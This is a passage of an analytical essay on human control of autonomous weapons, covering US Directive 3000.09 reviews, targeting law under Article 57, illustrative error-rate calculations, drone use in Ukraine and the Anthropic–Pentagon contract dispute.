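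The Protocol leaves the procedure to each state. Military lawyers usually lead the review, with advice from engineers and sometimes doctors. No international body checks their conclusions, and states do not have to publish them. Of the more than 170 parties to the Protocol, only about twenty are generally known to have a standing procedure, although others may carry out reviews without saying so. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Directive 3000.09 makes the armed services responsible for legal reviews whenever they acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

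Software makes it hard to say when a weapon is new. Suppose that a year after the review, the contractor retrains the munition on 10,000 more images. The airframe, the warhead and the name of the target profile stay the same, but the munition may now attack some objects it used to ignore. The 300 clean trials were run on the old version. A correction to the battery display would not need a fresh legal review, and a new profile for fuel trucks clearly would, but the retraining falls between the two. If the munition could keep learning in the field, it would change without anyone deciding to change it, and the review would cover only the version that left the factory.

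Reviewers could deal with this by approving a range of changes in advance and naming the changes that require a new review. Slow reviews leave known faults in service, but an unreviewed correction can introduce a fault that nobody knows about. The directive contains this tension because it requires engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways, but also to test changes to make sure critical safety features still work.

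### The senior review in Directive 3000.09

The United States also requires a separate policy review by senior officials, under Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The department first issued the directive in November 2012, and as of March 2026 the latest revision dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department met its early September deadline, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the review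 process.

Under that text, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding (making it available for operational use).

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
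| Human judgement | The design gives commanders and operators the means to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits | The weapon will finish within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator | Operators have clear procedures for switching functions on and off |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and staff monitor changes in use and surroundings |
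| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a further review |

The officials who decide on approval first review the weapon fairly late. In most programmes, formal development comes after the preliminary design review, so the requirement and the outline of the design already exist by then. The officials can refuse approval, but if the requirement rules out a radio link, they must either assess a munition without one or send the whole project back.

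A modified weapon needs new approval if it differs substantially from the approved version in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures. This is a reasonable way to handle changing software, but it does not define "substantially". The service that owns the weapon also has to recognise the change and submit it, and that service usually wants to avoid delay. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service or agency asks.

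The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review. A crew-supervised weapon that targets incoming missiles, such as Phalanx, does not need the review when it defends a crewed ship against a sudden or massed attack. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects are also exempt. The directive does not cover mines or cyber capabilities at all, and Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has flown armed drones.

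The most important exemption is for semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive, these attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Our munition searches for a type of vehicle, so it is autonomous and needs the review. In a harder case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that the operator selected.

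A weapon may also be semi-autonomous only because its users choose to operate it that way. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to strike. The directive exempts such a weapon if the armed forces do not intend to use it autonomously, and it forbids commanders to use it autonomously later without the required approval. Removing the operator's final decision might take only a change of settings and procedures, which is much easier than rebuilding a weapon that lacks the capability.

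The 2023 revision clarified the senior review with a flowchart and the working group, but it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense, a news site. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but the services must still test weapons and review their legality. Congress has since required the department to report each waiver within 30 days, with its reasons and expected duration, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Human Rights Watch wanted more openness than this, since the public may still never learn which weapons the officials considered.

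In 2026 the government pressed for faster acquisition and deployment. NSPM-11 calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also requires rigorous testing. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a new command meant to deal with an acquisition system that has not kept pace with technology. In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to reform the lengthy approval process for anti-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

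Senator Ruben Gallego had written to Hegseth a week after the presidential memorandum, warning that a rushed update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that adversaries might provoke such incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who wrote the 2015 paper with Scharre and later worked on the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, was less worried. He told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. Soldiers have strong reasons to reject a weapon that might hit them. Their reasons are weaker when the weapon works well against launchers and its mistakes harm lorry drivers instead, so the military's interest in reliability cannot fully replace an outside check.

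### Purchase, doctrine and training

A buyer can use the purchase contract to insist on information it will need to control the weapon later, such as test results, a description of the training data and notice of every software change. This matters particularly to a state that buys a finished munition abroad, because it had no say in the design and may have no other way to get the information for its own weapons review.

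Doctrine sets out when and how forces should use a weapon, and for some weapons it provides most of the control. Some missiles lock onto a target only after launch and will attack any suitable object in the area the seeker can see. Directive 3000.09 still classes them as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics and procedures that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in that area. If a crew fires the same missile too early or into a crowded area, the missile itself selects which object to attack.

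The directive requires the services to certify that operators are trained to exercise judgement and use the weapon lawfully. Commanders must also understand how its autonomy works and where it fails, including when an enemy interferes. For our munition, they should know that it misidentifies pipe lorries and that the test range had no wet forests. Training that only teaches people which buttons to press may do harm, because a smooth demonstration gives them confidence without showing them the weapon's limits. The US Patriot missile crews that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 had training that encouraged trust in the automatic system. Doctrine and training also have to change with the software, or operators' understanding of the weapon will be out of date.

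### Responsible innovation

All of this assumes that developers know what kind of control to build in and have a reason to do so. Roff and Moyes discuss developers' reasons in terms of responsible innovation. This approach treats technology as partly a product of social and political choices and holds researchers responsible for trying to prevent harmful consequences.

Scientists' efforts to restrain dangerous research have had mixed results. In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on states to renounce nuclear weapons, but the conferences that followed did not stop nuclear research. Biologists had more success in the 1970s, when they halted work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because they were concerned about its possible dangers. The biologists could largely regulate their own laboratories, whereas weapons engineers work to a customer's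 requirements. Much of the engineers' work is also secret for military or commercial reasons, which limits the public discussion that might influence a design.

Roff and Moyes also observed in 2016 that designers had no agreed form of human control to aim for. They concluded that without an external expectation of meaningful human control, it "may be unreasonable" to expect responsible innovation "to happen on its own". Their doubt seems justified, because an engineer who adds a link, a log and a cautious threshold produces a heavier, more expensive munition that destroys fewer launchers. Unless the buyer asks for these features, the engineer may lose the contract to a competitor. Since then, policies such as Directive 3000.09 have given US designers more to aim for, but their customer, the Department of Defense, wrote that directive and can change it.

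### Can a supplier's contract terms act as a control?

Suppliers can try to restrain the customer instead. The US Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore mainly about who had the right to set the limit.

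After Anthropic refused to remove the restrictions, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 under two statutes. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, as its appeal brief set out (Anthropic, 2026). A federal court in California suspended one designation on 26 March, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other on 8 April. At a hearing in May, one of the appeals court's three judges called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government", but Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* described the panel as sceptical of Anthropic overall.

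On 27 August the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the designation before her was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She wrote that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The Washington case was still pending. Pentagon official Emil Michael responded that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

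The ruling protects a supplier that refuses a use of its product, but it does not make the refusal binding on the armed forces. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that the department remained free to change suppliers and planned to stop using Anthropic's products by 30 September. If another company accepts the work without the restriction, the refusal will have changed who supplies the model and perhaps its quality, but not what the weapon may do.

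Even if the restriction had been accepted, it would have covered less than it might seem. "Fully autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, so a drone like the Altius might or might not count as one, depending on how its crew operated it. The restriction would also have allowed systems that recommend targets to people. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign against Iran. A supplier may also be unable to find out how the armed forces use its software on classified networks.

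It is also reasonable to object on principle that elected governments answer to voters for the way they fight, while companies do not. A company that could switch off a model during an operation would also make the weapon less reliable, and reliability is one of Roff and Moyes's elements of control. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts, subject to temporary waivers, with companies that repeatedly depart from its policies. That order is widely seen as a response to the dispute, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations.

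The objection is strongest against a remote off-switch and weaker against a term that the buyer knowingly accepts before signing, since companies are generally free to decide what they sell and for what purpose. The supplier may also know better than anyone where its model fails, so a refusal to let customers use the model in a weapon can serve as a technical warning, much like a manufacturer's load limit for a crane.

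The rule against unapproved modifications could even strengthen human control before hostilities. If a supplier cannot quietly update the model inside a weapon, the weapon in service is more likely to be the one that testers and lawyers examined. But the rule still lets the government approve a change without a new review. A limit in legislation would bind the department whichever company supplied the software, and a future administration could not remove it by rewriting a contract or a directive.

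## During hostilities: what a commander must know and limit

Other people fix what the launcher-hunting munition can recognise and what its operator can see before a commander in the field receives it. The commander must still decide whether to use it at a given place and time, and within what limits. That decision is the core of the in bello layer, and it comes near the end of a longer process of choosing targets.

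### From objective to damage assessment

Armed forces distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting, mainly by how much time they have. In deliberate targeting, staff find and study a target early enough to schedule a strike. Dynamic targeting follows much the same steps, but faster, against targets that appear unexpectedly. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who spoke to more than fifty practitioners, describes a deliberate mission in *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post. An F-16 pilot drops satellite-guided bombs on a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

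Most of the thinking is done before take-off. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have checked that the compound is a lawful target. Staff have also estimated the collateral damage (the incidental harm to civilians) and recommended the type and number of bombs. The pilot receives these results along with the coordinates, the aim points and a weather forecast.

The pilot then works through six steps that the military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The pilot finds the compound by navigating to it. Fixing it would normally mean identifying it with the aircraft's sensors, but the weather prevents that, so the pilot relies on the staff's earlier checks. A building needs little tracking. The "target" step includes considering the law and the risk to civilians, which the staff have already done. Because they expect little collateral damage, the pilot may not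 have to ask for final approval. To engage, the pilot presses the release when the bomb's computer suggests the moment. The assessment may establish only that the bomb hit, and other people must find out what effect it had. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse the law at any step.

Ekelhof thinks that asking whether this pilot has meaningful control may be a mistake. Many people share control at different stages, so it may be better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. This is hard to reconcile with Roff and Moyes's view that orders from the operational level cannot substitute for control at the tactical level. Taken literally, their rule seems to make a routine bombing raid unacceptable. But the staff in Ekelhof's example examined a specific compound and the harm that bombing it might cause. Roff and Moyes's main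 concern is that a person should judge each attack, and here several people did, even if the pilot wasn't one of them.

Our munition changes what the staff are able to examine:

| Step | F-16 against a compound | Munition searching for launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Staff approve one compound | Staff approve a type of vehicle and a search area |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Staff study the compound's surroundings | Staff must consider everywhere a launcher might be |
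| Find | The pilot flies to known coordinates | The munition searches |
| Fix and track | Staff identified the building in advance | Software matches a vehicle to the target profile and follows it |
| Target | Staff settled the legal questions before take-off | Nobody considers this particular vehicle or what is next to it |
| Engage | The pilot releases the bomb | The munition dives |
| Assess | The pilot reports, and others gather more evidence | People need another source of evidence if the munition sent none |

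In both missions people make the important judgements early. The F-16's staff have studied the object they are judging, but the munition's staff and commander must make judgements about a vehicle that nobody has yet seen.

### The commander's forecast

Roff and Moyes describe a commander who weighs the expected effects of a particular weapon in a particular setting against the risk of unwanted results, and accepts some risks up to a threshold. They add that forecasting is generally harder with a weapon that is less predictable, reliable or transparent, in a more complex setting, and over a wider area or a longer time.

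The ICRC sets a stricter test. Since nobody intervenes between activation and strike, the commander must make the legal assessment before activation and ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. Nobody could guarantee this for a weapon with any error rate. The ICRC softens the test by asking commanders to allow for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable", and elsewhere by asking for a reasonable degree of certainty about the weapon's effects.

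To judge proportionality, the commander must also predict the attack's military advantage, which can change during the search. If a launcher threatens troops at a river crossing at noon, destroying it then would give the attacker a large advantage. If the troops have withdrawn by three o'clock, the advantage is much smaller, but the munition would still attack the launcher.

### Five limits

A commander can make a weapon's effects easier to forecast by restricting what it may do. The ICRC wants a treaty to require limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and to require that people be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon. The ICRC would also confine autonomous weapons to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.

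The type of target matters because some objects keep their legal status longer than others. A submarine will still be a military objective in an hour, and its sonar signature is unlikely to resemble a merchant ship's. A utility truck taken over by soldiers may look exactly like one carrying a fleeing family. The ICRC would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military objectives by nature. Earlier versions of the Geneva text contained this restriction, but the draft that states considered in August 2026 did not. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore it.

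Area and duration both affect how many things other than its target the weapon will encounter. A smaller area is also easier to study beforehand, and a shorter period leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date. To some extent, a tighter limit on one can make up for a looser limit on the other. A commander who has watched a valley all morning may also reasonably allow a longer search there than in a valley known only from last week's photographs.

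Limiting the number of engagements caps the damage if the forecast is wrong. The Convention on Cluster Munitions provides some precedent by exempting certain weapons that have fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object.

Deactivation differs from the other four because it lets people correct the forecast after launch. It works only if someone can see that circumstances have changed and still has time to act. Where intervention isn't feasible, the ICRC wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, but does not accept that such a mechanism is enough to fulfil the duty of precaution, since a timer can't detect who has driven into the area.

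### An invented example

Suppose our munition wrongly matches a proportion *p* of the civilian vehicles it meets, say 1%. (All the numbers here are invented, and a real value of *p* would have to come from testing.) If the munition meets *N* civilian vehicles, the expected number of wrong matches is *pN*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The commander first sends the munition to search 10 square kilometres with two civilian vehicles per square kilometre. It meets 20 vehicles, so the expected number of wrong matches is 0.2 and the chance of at least one is 18%. In a longer search, other vehicles replace those that leave, so if the munition meets five full sets of vehicles, *N* is five times as large.

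| Area | Sets of vehicles | Vehicles met | Expected wrong matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 1 | 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10 km² | 5 | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 km² | 1 | 200 | 2 | 87% |
| 100 km² | 5 | 1,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

Searching ten times the area with five times the traffic multiplies the expected number of errors by fifty, even though the munition itself is no worse. The larger search is in one sense easier to predict, because the commander can be almost certain that at least one error will occur. But the commander can't predict which vehicles the munition will match or who will be in them.

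A wrong match leads to a strike only if the weapon can still attack. Our munition destroys itself in its first attack, so it can't hit ten vehicles. But suppose there is one launcher in the area, which the munition always recognises and is equally likely to encounter at any point in the search. If the munition attacks the first match it finds, it will hit a civilian vehicle instead of the launcher about 9% of the time in the smallest search and about 90% of the time in the largest. In the largest search, the limit of one engagement reduces the expected loss from ten vehicles to about one, but the munition will still probably hit a civilian vehicle.

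Independence means that a wrong match with one vehicle doesn't change the chance of a wrong match with the next. A convoy of similar lorries would break this assumption, since software that mistakes one for a launcher will probably mistake them all. So would weather or light that affects every image on the same day. A second encounter with the same lorry isn't an independent trial either, so the example counts only new vehicles.

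As an extreme case, suppose that on one day in a hundred the light makes the munition match every vehicle, and that on all other days it makes no mistakes. The average error rate is still 1%, and the smallest search still has an expected 0.2 wrong matches. But the chance of at least one error falls from 18% to 1%, and on the bad day the munition matches all 20 vehicles. If the commander sends out ten munitions that day, all ten may fail. A commander who knows only the average can't tell whether errors are spread across many days or concentrated on a few.

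The inputs may also be wrong. If market day brings 20 vehicles per square kilometre instead of two, the smallest search carries the 87% risk shown in the third row of the table. Enemy decoys can also change the error rate. The calculation covers only mistaken identity, not harm to civilians near a launcher that the munition has correctly found.

### At sea, over a town and without a link

A warship's defensive gun, such as Phalanx, meets most of the limits with little effort from the commander, because it covers only the space around the ship and the crew can switch it off once the threat has passed. The ICRC describes similar limits on most current autonomous weapons, which armed forces mainly aim at missiles, radars and warships, usually keep away from civilians, and nearly always have an operator supervise in real time. In the formula, *N* is close to zero, so even a mediocre error rate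 produces few mistakes. The captain must still know whether a friendly helicopter or an airliner is nearby. The crew may have only seconds to intervene, but much less can change in that time than during a three-hour search over land.

Almost every part of the forecast becomes less reliable over a town. Traffic is dense and constantly changing, and soldiers may use the same buildings and vehicles as civilians. The ICRC also notes that damage to essential infrastructure can indirectly harm people well beyond the blast. A commander could try to compensate by limiting the search to one street for five minutes, but a commander who knows the launcher's location that precisely could probably use a weapon aimed at it.

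Ukraine's long-range drones present the same difficulty. Autonomy would clearly be useful because they fly beyond radio contact, but the Kyiv Independent reports that there is "no chance" Ukraine will let them select their own targets any time soon, because the drones spend too long over Russian cities and civilians.

When a weapon loses its communications link, its programming determines what it does next. It may abandon the attack, use a camera and software to steer towards a target the operator has already chosen, or look for a target itself. In the second case, a person has assessed the particular target, perhaps a few seconds earlier, but nobody can call off the strike if a child appears. In the third, the commander's forecast is the only human judgement about the attack.

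Jamming makes the third option tempting, but a 1907 convention on naval mines addressed a similar problem and included rules requiring mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC argues that a commander cannot excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that the chosen weapon made it impossible, if another weapon would have allowed it. At short range, for instance, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable keeps its link despite jamming, though there may be no such alternative for a target 100 kilometres away.

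### Autonomy on the battlefield in Ukraine

Most of the AI in drones over Ukraine has helped with strikes that people planned. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard described the usual arrangement as "task-level autonomy", in which the drone automates functions such as tracking and terminal guidance. Another developer said that both sides could already use more autonomy but seldom did.

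Terminal guidance, or steering in the last part of the flight, is the main answer to jamming. According to the military newsletter Trench Art, it spread widely among small, short-range attack drones in 2025 and reached medium-range ones in 2026. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that Ukrainian forces have attacked Russian supply trucks with one medium-range model, the Hornet, which has a range of more than 100 kilometres and costs about $6,000.

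Evidence of weapons choosing their own targets is weaker. The only source for the 2024 attack by ten drones near Bakhmut is Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Kyiv has not confirmed the attack and that the drones cut their own communications link before searching. If the account is accurate, the operators limited the area and the number of drones, but apparently not the type of target. Avoiding harm to anyone else, including people who were wounded or trying to surrender, would then have depended entirely on their being outside the area. Ukraine officially forbids autonomous final targeting of people, but officials have talked to defence companies about relaxing the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

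CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia's armed forces have "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat and kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Ukrainian analysts who examined captured V2Us found no equipment for operator control, but enough computing power to recognise targets on board. The lack of control equipment shows only that nobody was steering the drones, which could still have been flying blindly to preset coordinates. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on what observers saw the drones do, including select targets and fly in coordinated groups. An earlier CSIS report had found no fully autonomous systems on the Ukrainian battlefield, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

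The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks contained cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine the terrain images used for navigation and the code showing what the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe an operator chose the petrol station and left the drone to pick a final target there, such as a propane tank. This evidence is stronger than a developer's recollection, but it comes mostly from one side of the war, and the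 published photographs show other drones from the attacks, not the one that killed the three people.

If the experts are right, the operators had set fairly narrow limits on the drone, restricting it to one site and a specific kind of object. Those limits did little to protect the people there, because the operators had chosen a site that civilians use. A propane tank is not a military objective by nature, so the ICRC's proposed rule would have excluded it as a target. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. It did not mistake a person or a car for its target, so an estimate like the one for our munition, which counts only wrong matches, would have missed this risk.

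According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says Ukraine is testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Ukraine is also developing automated interceptors to shoot down Russian attack drones. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, deputy defence minister Yuriy Myronenko said that a complete system did not yet exist but that some devices had parts of it. An interceptor's target is a weapon with nobody on board, so the forecast is much more like the one for a ship's gun. But the interceptor leaves its launcher and may fly over towns, so its commander would still need to know which friendly aircraft were in the air and where the wreckage might fall.

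## Whether every attack needs its own human judgement

When a weapon searches for targets without a radio link, the commander's forecast at launch may be the only human judgement about what it will strike. Roff and Moyes argued in 2016 that one such judgement must not cover more than one attack, so a drone with four missiles would need a new human order before each new attack, however good its software is. Whether they are right depends on what the law requires of people who plan attacks, and on how much can count as a single attack.

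### The argument from Article 57

The argument is spread over two parts of their briefing paper. Put in order, it has four premises and two conclusions:

1. The law of attack binds human beings, not machines.
2. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places duties of care and precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so these people must take precautions for each attack.
3. Taking precautions requires judgement about particular circumstances, including the area and period in which the weapon will operate.
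4. The more that counts as one attack, the less the person judging it knows about each part, until that person can predict little or nothing.
5. A human must therefore make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level, and orders from higher levels are no substitute.
6. A weapon may not move from one attack to another unless a human orders it to.

Even if every attack needs its own human judgement, a commander can judge two attacks at the same time and order both, for example on two radars at known sites. The rule mainly affects a second attack that the commander could not foresee well enough to judge.

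### Duties that bind people

Hardly anybody disputes the first premise. Roff points out in a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law that the US *Law of War Manual* applies distinction and proportionality to persons, not weapons. Wood, who opposes much of the argument, also insists that machines only execute processes and never decide anything. The 2025 article *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes distinction as a requirement on combatants, and argues that critics misunderstand it when they object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones.

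But people can often use a device to carry out a duty. A gunner who must aim at a lawful target, for example, may let a computer work out the trajectory. Lena Trabucco, an international law specialist, notes in writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control. According to a 2023 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Germany has argued that precautions do not necessarily require human intervention if users have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will behave foreseeably and lawfully.

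For the second premise, Roff and Moyes infer that the drafters of Article 57 intended people to use their judgement attack by attack. The negotiating record that Sari cites is less clear. Switzerland and Austria thought that only the higher levels of command could realistically carry out the article's duties. The ICRC explained that it had proposed flexible wording so that each party could make the rule more precise to suit how its own forces were organised.

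The article's text supports them better than its drafters' intentions do. It requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean the particular people or objects rather than a category. Someone who knows that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives still has to establish whether the vehicle in front of a sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Sari divides verification into four steps: gathering information, assessing its reliability, determining the target's legal status, and confirming that the target about to be hit is the one examined in the earlier steps. With our launcher-hunting munition, staff can do much of the early work before launch, but the last step has to wait until the munition has found a vehicle. Sari therefore concludes that the operator of such a weapon cannot complete the duty to verify when activating it.

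If that is correct, either the munition is unlawful or its software may carry out part of the verification. Article 57 does not settle which, because it requires only what is feasible. The negotiators rejected an absolute duty to ensure correct identification because they considered it unrealistic. An army might say that no further check was feasible once the munition had been launched, but that excuse is weak if the army could have used a weapon that allowed one.

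Several states find a stronger basis for human involvement in another part of Article 57, the duty to cancel or suspend an attack in certain circumstances. SIPRI reports that they read it as requiring human judgement while force is being applied. A gun crew cannot cancel a shell in flight, but nobody thinks this makes artillery unlawful. The duty must therefore depend partly on what is possible, which leaves open whether an army may choose a weapon whose attacks cannot be cancelled for hours.

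### Where one attack ends

The argument over whether every attack needs its own human judgement depends on how much counts as one attack, and there is no agreement on that. The Asser Institute (2024), a Dutch centre for international law, gives an example from the work of its researcher Jonathan Kwik. At noon a commander activates an autonomous weapon against a tank platoon, and it fires seven shots at four tanks. At three o'clock the commander uses it against four tanks guarding a city's main routes, and it fires six shots.

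| What counts as one attack | Attacks that day |
|---|---|
| Each shot | 13 |
| All shots at the same target | 8 |
| Shots close together in time and space | 5 |
| Each activation | 2 |

Kwik prefers to count five attacks, presumably because the platoon's tanks stood together while the other four guarded separate roads. In *The Scope of an Autonomous Attack* (2024), Kwik argues that counting each shot as one attack would rule out autonomous weapons entirely, while counting each activation as one would permit extensive autonomous activity. Kwik takes a middle course and groups engagements that are close in time and space. How close they must be depends on the context.

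Governments and experts disagree widely about what counts as an attack. The United States considers that a single firing may be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. Some experts at a 2022 SIPRI workshop said that "every shot is an attack". Roff and Moyes reject that view and accept that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects. They do not say how far apart the objects may be or how long the attack may last, so they leave undefined the limit that their rule forbids weapons to cross.

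Whether anyone has judged a particular explosion can depend on where one attack ends and the next begins. Suppose an army lays anti-tank mines across a mountain pass an hour before an enemy column arrives, and six vehicles set them off within minutes. It seems natural to call this one attack, which the officer who ordered the mines has judged. Seven months later, a tractor sets off a seventh mine. The officer's judgement still covers this explosion if laying the field was the attack, but if the explosions in one attack must be close together in time, nobody has judged this one.

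The further a swarm spreads out, the harder it is to justify relying on a single human judgement for all its attacks. Some existing munitions release several smaller ones over a group of targets that a person has chosen, and each of these picks its own target within the group, according to the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2021). If the group is a single tank column, one judgement can reasonably cover them all. This is harder to say of ten drones that spread out over fifty kilometres to look for tanks, since the surroundings of each strike may have nothing in common. Roff and Moyes foresaw this problem. Similarly, *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that with swarms and more mobile weapons, users may not always know exactly where and when an attack will take place.

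A drone might patrol a coast for 20 hours and fire at four radars, many kilometres apart, in the first, sixth, thirteenth and nineteenth hours. This is one attack if each activation of the drone counts as an attack, but four if strikes are grouped by time and place. If it is four, the drone would need new orders unless the commander had been able to judge and order all four attacks at the start.

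A ban on second attacks that no human has ordered does not limit how long a weapon may wait before its first. Our munition could circle for the same 20 hours as the patrol drone and then destroy itself attacking a single launcher. The ban would not affect it, because it attacks only once, yet the commander's information would be at least as old as it was when the drone attacked its last radar.

The rule also gives results few people would want if "attack" is defined too narrowly. The ICRC treats each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack. If the rule strictly required a new order for each one, a ship's Phalanx could not fire at a second incoming missile until someone told it to.

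### How a wider attack dilutes judgement

Roff and Moyes's fourth premise addresses long waits. Suppose, using an invented figure, that each hour there is a 5% chance of a change that would make a strike on a given place unlawful, such as a family moving into an empty building. If the chance is the same every hour and nothing changes back, the probability that the commander's original judgement still holds after *t* hours is 0.95ᵗ, which is 95% after one hour, 77% after five and 36% after twenty. A commander who reconsidered every hour with current information would keep that probability at 95% or above.

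The problem in this example is the delay between the judgement and the use of force, however an attack is defined. A commander could approve twenty separate attacks at dawn, one for each of the next twenty hours. Each would have its own human judgement, but the last would rest on information as old as in one long attack. Roff and Moyes can answer this case because they also require a person to start the process while the information is still relevant. But their answer then depends more on that requirement than on requiring a separate judgement for each attack.

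A wide definition of an attack can also change how commanders weigh civilian harm. Suppose a weapon destroys five launchers, four in open desert and one beside a clinic. If these are five attacks, the expected harm at the clinic has to be justified by the advantage of destroying one launcher. If they are one attack, it can be justified by the advantage of destroying all five. The strike beside the clinic might be excessive under the narrow definition and lawful under the wide one, although the people in the clinic face the same danger.

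Roff and Moyes do not give this example, but it supports their warning that requiring weapons to "comply with the law" is not enough as long as states can stretch the law's main terms. They wanted a requirement of meaningful human control partly to resist that stretching. This is probably the most durable part of their argument, because it requires only that an attack have some boundary that new technology cannot keep expanding, wherever exactly that boundary lies.

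### Judgement above the tactical level

The fifth point also specifies who must judge, and excludes commanders above the tactical level. In military practice, people at several levels share this work. The British manual that Sari quotes extends responsibility for precautions to anyone with any discretion in how to carry out the attack, from "commanders-in-chief and their planning staff to single soldiers". The United States has told the Geneva group that different people in a command perform different duties. For example, the commander who controls the necessary resources may decide whether a precaution is feasible, while another unit warns civilians. As in the F-16 raid, staff may make most of the legal judgements before take-off.

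The Danish and Norwegian military manuals state that putting a person or object on an approved target list does not fulfil the duty to verify it. Forces must keep reassessing the target until they attack, and the Norwegian manual also requires them to identify a person again after losing sight of that person. British guidance gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation using it has moved elsewhere.

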